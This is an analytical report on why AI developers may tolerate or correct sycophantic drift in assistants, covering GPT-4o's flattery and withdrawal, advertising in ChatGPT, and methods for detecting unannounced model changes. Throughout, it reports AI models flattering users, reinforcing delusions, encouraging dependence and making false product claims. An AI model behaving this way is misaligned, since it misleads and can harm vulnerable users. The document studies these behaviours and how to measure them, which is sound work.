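| G, regulation | Fines and compulsory changes | Little, since lawyers estimate it |
| L, liability | Settlements, judgments and legal fees | Little, since claims may arrive years later |

A hypothetical company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, which brings in $240 million a year. The drift adds 1 percent to revenue, or $2.4 million, and a fix would cost $0.5 million, so correcting the drift would cost $2.9 million in total. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose $3.4 million: $0.6 million from departing subscribers, $0.4 million from lost trust and $2.4 million from legal and regulatory risk. Correcting the drift is therefore less expensive. But a product team that sees only the departures will compare $2.9 million with $0.6 million and leave the drift alone.

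### The revenue side at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff could easily see GPT-4o's gains. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that training on user feedback significantly raised the number of daily users. A person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". According to a longer text of the article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution on internal dashboards and praised it at staff meetings.

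The method, which staff called "local user preference optimization", used head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people choose between two models' answers. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

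Most daily users pay nothing, so their number doesn't measure revenue, and no published figure converts the "wow" bump into dollars. The report also attributes the bump to training on user preferences as a whole, not to flattery alone.

### The backlash against GPT-5

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI reported in its launch post that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

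Users immediately protested the removal of GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that said the model had helped its writer through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers, the users whose departure would have reduced its revenue most directly. Later that month it made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports OpenAI's claim that internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

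A company that only corrected its assistant's flattery might face a much smaller protest than OpenAI did, because OpenAI changed several other things on the same day. It withdrew the older models without warning, and some people lost a tool their work depended on. VentureBeat reports that early users found basic errors in GPT-5's maths and logic, and that the system for sending each question to a suitable version of the model failed for part of a day.

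### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5 percent by the end of the year.

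This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's managers thought the correction had a commercial cost, but it does not show that they planned to reverse it. That same month, according to Low's copy of the Journal article, OpenAI said it had achieved a 65 percent reduction in replies that fell short of its rules on mental health. The company had also declared a code orange over the sycophancy in the spring. It seems to have been trying to reduce the most dangerous replies while winning back people who missed GPT-4o's manner.

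Altman went further in December and declared a "code red". Schechner and colleagues report that he told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". These signals included the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that training and could now get the benefits. In his memo, he also called for more personalisation and said the company should be at the top of LM Arena.

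An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Google had just released a stronger model, which was a more obvious cause of the alarm than flattery. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Fortune (2025) that the company needed to focus on improving its models in key areas. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that the company had used such alerts before. Still, the memo shows that a company can correct a model and then, within months, return to the kind of training that helped cause the fault. Whether the fault returns depends on how well the new checks work.

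### Did people use ChatGPT less?

Outside estimates of ChatGPT's use after August are mixed. Apptopia, an app analytics firm, estimated that Americans' time in the app peaked at 28 minutes a day on 30 July 2025 and had fallen to 20.5 minutes by the autumn. Among the youngest adults, it fell from 31 minutes to 18. In a separate analysis, Apptopia found that the number of daily users worldwide had been flat or slightly down since early September.

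A TechCrunch article, *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use*, suggests that the less sycophantic update in April and the less personable GPT-5 may have contributed to the slowdown. The timing gives this only weak support. July's peak came three months after OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update and eight days before GPT-5 came out. Any comparison that starts from a peak will tend to show a fall. Competition from Google's Gemini can't explain all of the decline, since time in the app was already falling before Gemini's popularity surged in September.

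The decline disappears over a longer period. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that people spent 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app in November 2025, about 6 percent more than in March. Both the peak of the flattery and its correction fell between those months, so their effects may have cancelled out, or neither may have been large.

Even if the correction shortened people's sessions, it may not have cost the company much subscription revenue. The TechCrunch article reports that the app was keeping its core users while time spent and visits declined, and a subscriber who chats for 20 minutes pays the same as one who chats for 28. A company whose advertising revenue depended on how long people used the app would lose more.

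### Why waiting makes correction dearer

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, before many people could have built habits around it. But GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 15 months when GPT-5 replaced it. Altman said afterwards that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that removing the old models suddenly had been a mistake.

In the invented example, suppose the company waits a year, and one subscriber in 200 becomes so attached to the flattering assistant that they will cancel if it changes. R does not include these subscribers, because they would have stayed if the assistant had never drifted. Losing all 5,000 of them would cost another $1.2 million a year, which raises the left side of the inequality from $2.9 million to $4.1 million. The right side is still $3.4 million, so the correction would no longer pay off, although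 it would have if made in the first month.

Waiting can also increase the expected losses, as evidence of harm accumulates and claims become more likely. If the chance of the $120 million penalty rises from 2 to 3 percent, the right side becomes $4.6 million and correction pays again. The decision may therefore depend on small changes in a probability that nobody can measure well, and managers who want to keep the drift can easily choose the lower figure.

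Both pressures acted on GPT-4o after its return. In a public question session in late October 2025, Altman said the model was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, reprinted from the Journal. By then, OpenAI knew about the harm and kept selling access. That is stronger evidence of tolerance than anything on the public record about the HH launch. But OpenAI also had reasons besides revenue to keep GPT-4o, since many adults had asked for it and one man credits it with talking him out of suicide. OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer.

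OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This share probably understates how many people liked the model, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it again for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. By then the company faced 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT, which a California judge had agreed to consolidate.

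More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them against GPT-4o's retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1 percent could be about 100,000 people, and reports that some were recreating the model through OpenAI's service for developers. The Decoder reports that a Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27 percent of posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Most of the posts did not show clear attachment, and some people may simply have preferred GPT-4o's writing.

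OpenAI did not back down this time. It had spent six months reducing the cost of removal, first by closing the model to free users, then by making the replacements warmer and waiting for most subscribers to move. Gradual withdrawal costs the company less than sudden withdrawal, but it leaves the most attached users with the harmful version for longest. Platformer recommends giving people several months' notice before a model disappears, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm, but that is a long time to keep offering an assistant that feeds some users' delusions.

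### Has correction lasted?

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. OpenAI also says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model. Both figures come from the company's own tests, and a model could do well on the self-harm test while still praising bad business plans.

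Independent research found similar results. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage dependence. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 during the code red, after executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. So competitive pressure did not simply bring back GPT-4o's faults, although most of the work on GPT-5.2 probably came before Altman's memo.

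Milder agreement is harder to rule out. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, published in September 2026, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then in a new chat that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with "part of" the first claim and "broadly" with the second. One person's five informal tests prove little, but agreement this mild would bring few complaints and no lawsuits.

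### Customers who pay for accuracy

Business customers give a developer a reason to correct drift before any scandal. A firm that uses an assistant to check contracts or write software loses money when the assistant approves a mistake, and it can test rival products on its own work. The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* describes an Oxford study in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer while instructing them to preserve factual accuracy. The warmer versions were 60 percent more likely to answer incorrectly, and the gap widened when users said they were sad. A developer that restores warmth to please consumers therefore risks selling its business customers a less accurate product, unless it can keep the consumer and business versions separate.

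These customers have become very valuable. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) says Anthropic's coding tool had become a leading product for developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses. Both reports show that a developer has a lot to lose if its models become less reliable at work, though neither says that customers switched because of flattery.

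Consumers can leave too. One in five people who use AI apps now uses more than one, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). This makes it easier to switch, both for people tired of flattery and for those who miss it once it is removed. Competition on trust favours correction only if customers can tell which assistant is more honest, but participants in the experiments on personal conflicts often described the flattering chatbot as objective.

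### A market model of safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses when competition makes companies spend more on safety. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot makes a harmful mistake, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays through its reputation or a fine. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, negotiates a fee with each firm, and then each firm decides how much training to add. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

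c = a + b/x^β

where x is the effective amount of safety data, b is how costly mistakes are, β is how quickly extra data reduces them, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. If A measures how much a firm's profit suffers from higher unit costs, and each unit of data costs λ, the firm stops buying when the next unit saves only what it costs. That happens at

x = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

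With β equal to 1, making mistakes four times as costly doubles the amount of safety data.

Competition raises A above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. With five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, A is 2.3 times that level, and each firm aims for about 53 percent more safety data when β is 1. More rivals can still reduce the total, since each firm earns less and has less to protect. The provider may also spend too little on training, because the training benefits every firm but the provider's fees recover only part of the gain.

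The result depends on assumptions that suit a travel agency better than a consumer chatbot. Tsoy assumes a single provider, similar firms and perfectly enforced regulation, and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the main version, only the firms that use the model pay for accidents. More importantly, Tsoy assumes that every mistake costs somebody in the market money and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. The second of these conflicts with OpenAI's admission that less sycophancy can mean less satisfaction. The first fails if customers don't mind being flattered, because b is then close to zero for that fault and the formula gives almost no spending on it. If customers enjoy flattery, each "accident" earns money, and competition would push firms away from correcting it. Fines or liability could make b positive again.

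### Three kinds of product

The balance of incentives therefore depends on what the customer is buying. The table gives the likely pattern, inferred from the evidence above.

| Product | What agreeableness earns | What correction costs | Strongest reason to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistant | More frequent use and perhaps more renewals | Protests from attached users | Ridicule, lawsuits and rivals |
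| Companion app | Possibly much of the product's appeal | The relationship users pay for | Regulation, lawsuits or a supplier's rules |
| Workplace tool | Pleasanter work for staff, little for the employer | Disrupted procedures | Mistakes that cost the customer money |

Employers sign the contracts for workplace tools, but employees rate the answers. If an employer bases renewal on a staff satisfaction survey, the developer has much the same incentive to leave drift uncorrected as it does with consumers. Businesses also have their own reasons to resist change. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after removing it from ordinary chats.

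Companion apps have the weakest commercial reason to correct themselves. A former OpenAI employee told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika merely began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Replika ran on OpenAI's technology at the time, and some OpenAI staff thought the app was too risky to supply. The companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. A supplier can impose limits that an app's maker would not choose, as long as the maker cannot easily find another supplier. In October 2025, with growth slowing, OpenAI said it would allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

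## Does advertising strengthen the incentive?

Unlike a flat subscription, advertising gives a company a reason to want longer conversations. But a company usually loses more when a subscriber leaves than when a free user does, so a company without ads can have a stronger reason to keep an agreeable assistant as it is.

### What one more message is worth

Suppose a message costs 0.2 cents to serve. If a subscriber on a flat fee sends ten more messages, the company loses 2 cents, because the fee stays the same. If the service is free and each message earns an average of 0.5 cents in advertising, the company makes 3 cents on the ten. A company that charges 0.5 cents a message makes the same 3 cents, but its customers have a reason to keep conversations short, since they pay for each message.

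Heavy use of a flat-fee product can be very expensive for the provider. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence*, an investment firm's report, describes users of coding tools who ran up more than $35,000 of use in a month while paying $200. OpenAI's terms for free users reflect the value of a message funded by advertising. People on the free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

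These sums leave out whether the user comes back. Suppose a typical user sends 300 messages a month, and an update makes each user one percentage point more likely to stay another month. That increase is worth 1 percent of the monthly profit from each user, as the last column of the table shows.

| How the company earns money | Ten extra messages | One point more likely to stay |
|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | −2 cents | +19.4 cents |
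| 0.5 cents a message from the customer | +3 cents | +0.9 cents |
| 0.5 cents a message from advertisers | +3 cents | +0.9 cents |
| $8 subscription with advertising | +3 cents | +8.9 cents |

For the company with the $20 subscription, the higher renewal rate brings in enough revenue to cover 97 extra messages per user. It therefore has a much stronger reason than the advertising-funded company to keep drift that makes people renew, although it would earn more if they renewed and sent fewer messages. It also needs free users to return often enough to become subscribers. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings, and set its target of 5 percent more daily users, before it sold any advertising in ChatGPT.

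Chai Research's companion-chatbot experiment suggests how the two revenue models could favour different assistants. The version that selected replies to keep the conversation going lengthened conversations more, while the version that selected replies users would not ask to replace brought more users back. A company that charges a flat fee would prefer the second version. If total messages rise in proportion to both conversation length and retention, the first version produces 39 percent more messages and the second 29 percent more, so a company paid by advertisers would prefer the first. Selecting for both signals gave the highest retention and, on the same assumption, 52 percent more messages, so both companies would choose that version if they could build it.

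### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

In October 2024, Sam Altman told a Harvard audience that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). He said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February.

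The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for users on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI does not show ads on its more expensive plans or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. By 21 October, it had extended advertising to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* gives an analyst's estimate that about 60,000 advertisers were active at the start of that month.

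OpenAI's US ad pilot was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year after six weeks, according to Babu's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). By 31 August the rate had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* puts that at about 2.5 percent of the company's total revenue.

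OpenAI's advertising run rate of $1 billion a year comes to about a dollar for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI therefore has little to gain at present from prolonging a free user's conversations. But in April it told investors to expect $100 billion from advertising by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). With the same number of users, that would be about $100 each, slightly more than a Go subscription. The forecast may be far too high, but managers who plan around it have reason to care about free users' habits now.

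More messages do not automatically mean more advertising revenue. According to OpenAI's advertising guide, advertisers pay for views or clicks, and in most campaigns they now either pay by the click or set their bids to win outcomes such as purchases. An hour of small talk without a click earns nothing from a campaign billed by the click. Such campaigns reward conversations in which people want to buy something, which is a different distortion from rewarding long chats.

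OpenAI's rivals differ in their approach to advertising. Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried sponsored follow-up questions in 2024 and 2025, then gave up advertising because of concerns about trust, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. Google's advertising reports include searches made through its AI features, AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

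### Answers bent toward advertisers

An assistant might recommend a product because the product's maker paid. OpenAI promises that this will not happen. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you".

The company enforces the promise by running two systems. While the chat model writes its answer, a second model called the orchestrator reads the conversation, infers what the person might want to buy and turns this into search queries. The advertising system uses them to find ads, filters and scores the results, and holds an auction among the best. Asad Awan, who leads the work, says in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the auction resembles a second-price one, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. A more relevant ad can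 beat a higher bid, and the system may show no ad at all. By default, the chat model can't see which ad appeared.

This design should stop advertisers from paying to insert a sentence into an answer. It gives less protection against a bias that enters when the company chooses its next model. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of a model on separate groups of users, and the restaurant owner's plan for a second branch comes up in both. One version calls the plan bold, and the other asks about her losses. The first answer leaves her closer to buying an oven, so she is more likely to click an oven ad below it. If OpenAI counted advertising revenue when it compared the versions, flattery would raise the first version's score, even though neither version ever had access to the ads. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness would rule this out if its staff kept advertising results from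 the people who choose models. The principles do not mention such a barrier.

El and Zou's 2025 experiment gives indirect evidence on this risk. Small models trained to win over simulated shoppers made somewhat more false claims about products, despite instructions to be truthful. But those models were writing sales pitches, and the same false claim might do more damage coming from an adviser that users believe is neutral. The developer of such an adviser might also train it more carefully.

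OpenAI is also adding products in which it is harder to keep ads separate from answers. Advertisers can now sponsor a Business Agent, a chatbot that answers questions about their goods, and Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that OpenAI has extended these agents beyond the United States. A user who opens one at least knows that a seller is behind it. Separation is harder with dots, OpenAI's assistant that makes suggestions without being asked and can buy things. If a dot proposes a family outing and a venue has paid to be considered, the recommendation is itself the ad. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI may still put ads there, although the company says it does not use information from a person's dot to target ads.

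### Personality bent toward longer use

Advertising could also change an assistant's manner without favouring any advertiser. A company would only need to keep the version that people talk to most. OpenAI addresses this in its principles: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The posts announcing the February launch and the August revenue figure omit this pledge, but the help page still included it in October 2026.

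The pledge covers time spent but not return visits or daily users, which OpenAI staff monitor. Someone who opens ChatGPT six times a day for two minutes each gives OpenAI more opportunities to show ads than someone who has one long conversation about philosophy. Awan also denies that OpenAI uses ads to keep people on the platform longer. That may well be true of the advertising system, which chooses ads and not answers, but the people who train the chat model could still feel pressure from advertising targets.

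Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even separate, labelled ads would distort an assistant. They would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with the assistant and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. It also doubts that anyone can predict how a model will turn such goals into behaviour.

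The argument is sound within its limits, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. The company sells subscriptions and business contracts, and it made the absence of ads the theme of a Super Bowl campaign. It also claims that when someone asks for a recommendation, Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That ignores the incentive to keep users satisfied so that they renew. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave Claude more thumbs-up than usual in conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, and a subscription business could profit from that satisfaction too. The commitment to avoid ads is also not permanent, since Anthropic says only that it will explain its reasons if it revisits the decision.

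*OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, in The Decoder, reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over the ads. In her New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she acknowledged that the company's principles forbid pursuing engagement solely for advertising revenue. But she pointed to reports that it was already optimising for daily users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". She expected the first ads to follow the rules but feared that later ones would not.

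Hitzig gave up her job and had no rival product to sell, so she is a more disinterested critic than Anthropic, though anyone who resigns publicly has a reason to make the strongest case for leaving. Her claim about flattery is based on press reports and qualified with "likely", so her essay adds little to what was already known about GPT-4o. Her judgement that OpenAI may not keep its promises under commercial pressure carries more weight because she knows the company.

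Her precedent is Facebook, which promised its users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned the votes. This shows that a company funded by advertising can drop commitments that get in its way. It is weaker evidence that advertising changed the product, because no subscription-funded Facebook exists for comparison. ChatGPT offers a small but more direct example. AdExchanger reports that over a few months, OpenAI's ads went from a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label to no box and a label off to one side. OpenAI maintains that people can still tell ads from answers, but the change favours advertisers and came within a year of the ads' launch.

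Experiments at Chai and Meta showed that a company can make a chatbot more engaging by selecting or training it on users' reactions, but neither experiment compared different sources of revenue. Advertising is a major source of revenue for Meta, but OpenAI trained on a similar signal when ChatGPT's revenue came from subscriptions and business customers. The claim that advertising makes the assistant more flattering by rewarding longer use is therefore still an inference.

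### Access, advertisers and trust

Advertising helps pay for people who cannot or will not subscribe. Free and Go users make up the vast majority of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Without ads, OpenAI might give them a worse model or fewer messages. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* quotes Hitzig as writing that ads are not immoral, that AI is expensive to run, and that the task is to avoid both exclusion and manipulation. The need for money justifies showing ads, but not using engagement or advertising results to choose the assistant's personality. A company could forbid that use and still sell space below the answers.

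Advertisers may also restrain the assistant, since few want their brand beside a conversation about suicide. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, so it earns no advertising revenue directly from a person in crisis, but it can earn some from that person later. Awan described a user who talks about hiking on a trip and, days afterwards, sees an ad for discounted shoes while asking about a work email. Similarly, a person who grows attached to ChatGPT during conversations without ads may return with ordinary questions that do show ads. Advertisers also can't easily police how the assistant talks to users, because they can't see the conversations. They receive only totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI has told them not to expect reports on the prompts behind their ads.

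The threat that users will leave is more serious. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. The Next Web credits Anthropic's campaign with an 11 percent jump in Claude's daily users, although a Super Bowl campaign would probably have attracted some of them whatever its message. Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* argues that ads are a bigger risk for ChatGPT than for Google's Gemini because people already expect ads from Google. An advertising business can also hold back because of its own results, as Google did when it halved the number of ads it showed on phones.

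These pressures depend on users noticing a problem. People notice a badly labelled ad, and they complain or switch. The experiments on personal conflicts suggest that they are much less likely to notice when an assistant becomes slightly more agreeable. Distrust of ads could therefore keep paid recommendations out of OpenAI's answers while doing little to correct changes in its assistant's personality.

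### Comparisons that would test the claim

Comparing free ChatGPT users who see ads with those who have turned them off would not isolate the effect of ads. Those who opted out chose to do so and have lower message limits, so they would use ChatGPT differently anyway. OpenAI could solve this by hiding ads from a random group of free users without changing their limits. That would show how ads affect use and trust, but not how they affect the model's personality if both groups talk to the same model, because any drift would reach both. Comparing countries before and after ads arrive has the same weakness.

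Comparing companies avoids that problem. Researchers could put the same questions to successive versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and estimate the effect of advertising as

(change in ChatGPT's sycophancy) − (change in Claude's sycophancy)

over a period that begins before February 2026. If the share of flattering replies rose from 10 to 13 percent in ChatGPT and from 10 to 11 percent in Claude, the estimate would be two percentage points. With one company on each side, though, anything else that changed at only one of them would distort the result. OpenAI faced lawsuits over ChatGPT throughout this period and was trying to reduce sycophancy, which could hide an effect of advertising. Perplexity's move in the opposite direction would make a useful third case.

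OpenAI could run the best test itself. It could give two teams the same candidate models to choose from, showing one team advertising revenue and usage and the other only independent quality ratings. After a dozen or more rounds, outside evaluators would measure how often each team's chosen models flattered users. They should separately assess conversations about grief, loneliness and relationship distress, which OpenAI's *Ad policies* define as signs of personal vulnerability. If the team that saw the revenue figures kept choosing the more flattering model, the advertising incentive would be affecting the assistant's personality even if every ad were correctly labelled.

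## Can outsiders detect drift across unannounced updates?

Outsiders can detect a large change in an assistant's behaviour if they run the same test before and after an update. A modest rise in flattery is much harder to establish, particularly in the app that ordinary people use. OpenAI says it did not proactively announce its April 2025 GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle changes too, but outsiders still need their own measurements to check a company's claims.

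*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that some ChatGPT users already compare answers from different releases to spot shifts in sycophancy. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the questions have often changed along with the model. Researchers can avoid this by sending every version the same several hundred prompts. They need to send each prompt more than once, since the same version can be candid in one answer and flattering in the next. They also have to record which version answered and score all the answers in the same way, because a stricter grader would make the assistant look worse. Most importantly, they need answers collected before the update, since outsiders usually can't test a version after the company withdraws it.

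### The dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the first well-known attempt to detect such drift in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). On eight tasks, they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered to developers as dated snapshots. GPT-4 gave a direct answer to 97.6 percent of opinion-survey questions in March but only 23.4 percent in June. Its accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

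*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, argued that the results showed changed behaviour, not the lost capability that many people had inferred. A model can keep an ability that it no longer shows in response to a particular prompt. In the coding task, Chen and colleagues checked only whether the output ran as written, so a correct program failed if the model added an explanation around it. The arithmetic test had a worse flaw, since all 500 of its numbers were prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so what had looked like a collapse in arithmetic was a change in the model's habitual guess.

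The accuracy figures above come from a revision of the paper, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. The March version correctly classified 98 percent of primes and 70 percent of composites, so it was doing more than guessing "prime". But more than half of the composites in the range they drew from are even, whereas the critics had excluded numbers with factors below 30, so the March version could apparently recognise the easy composites. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were improving or declining in general.

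Someone tracking sycophancy can accept much of this criticism, because changed behaviour is what matters to users. It doesn't help the restaurant owner that the assistant could have questioned her plan if she had worded her message differently. But the one-sided test is a useful warning, because an assistant that contradicts everyone will get a perfect score on a sycophancy benchmark if the user is wrong in every prompt.

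*FIGS* (2026) guards against this by combining 390 sycophancy scenarios with 110 in which some validation is appropriate. An instruction to prioritise accuracy made all eight models tested less sycophantic, but they also failed more of the validation scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on these rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5 to 41.8 percent.

### The app and the developer interface

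Researchers usually access a model through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build the model into their own software. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96 percent of which relied mainly on APIs. The consumer app may add the company's system instructions, the user's memory profile, safety filters and a router that sends different questions to different models. A company can change any of these without changing the model's name.

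Klem and Peters sent four assistants the same accounts of personal conflicts through both routes. They measured how often each assistant validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing, or sided with whoever was asking. The table pools these measures.

| Assistant | Sycophancy through the API | Sycophancy through the consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
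| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The pooled figures don't show a much larger reversal in DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek told both parties to the same conflict that they were in the right 82.3 percent of the time through the API, but 43.0 percent through its consumer interface. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. Klem and Peters could not tell which part of each product caused the gap, and they accept that softened criticism is sometimes ordinary tact.

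In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. The researchers used temporary chats, so the results don't include any effect of memory.

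### When the name stays the same

Kirgis and colleagues also found an unannounced change in gpt-5-chat-latest, a model OpenAI offered developers that was supposed to behave like the one in ChatGPT. In August 2025, its responses to 14 opening prompts from an existing benchmark showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. When they repeated the test in early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor. GPT-5 graded both rounds, and GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, which suggests that the model had changed rather than the test. The change was for the better, but someone relying on the August results would have had no warning that they were out of date. The comparison covered only the API, so it does not show whether ChatGPT changed in the same way.

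Simpler tests can reveal that a provider has changed or swapped a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, meaning a word or part of a word. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages the logarithm of each token's probability over two periods, a₁ and a₂, and then averages the gaps across tokens:

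S = average of |a₁ − a₂|

The test checks whether S is too large to be chance by shuffling the responses between the two periods many times and counting how often S comes out at least as large. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Each endpoint was one model served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

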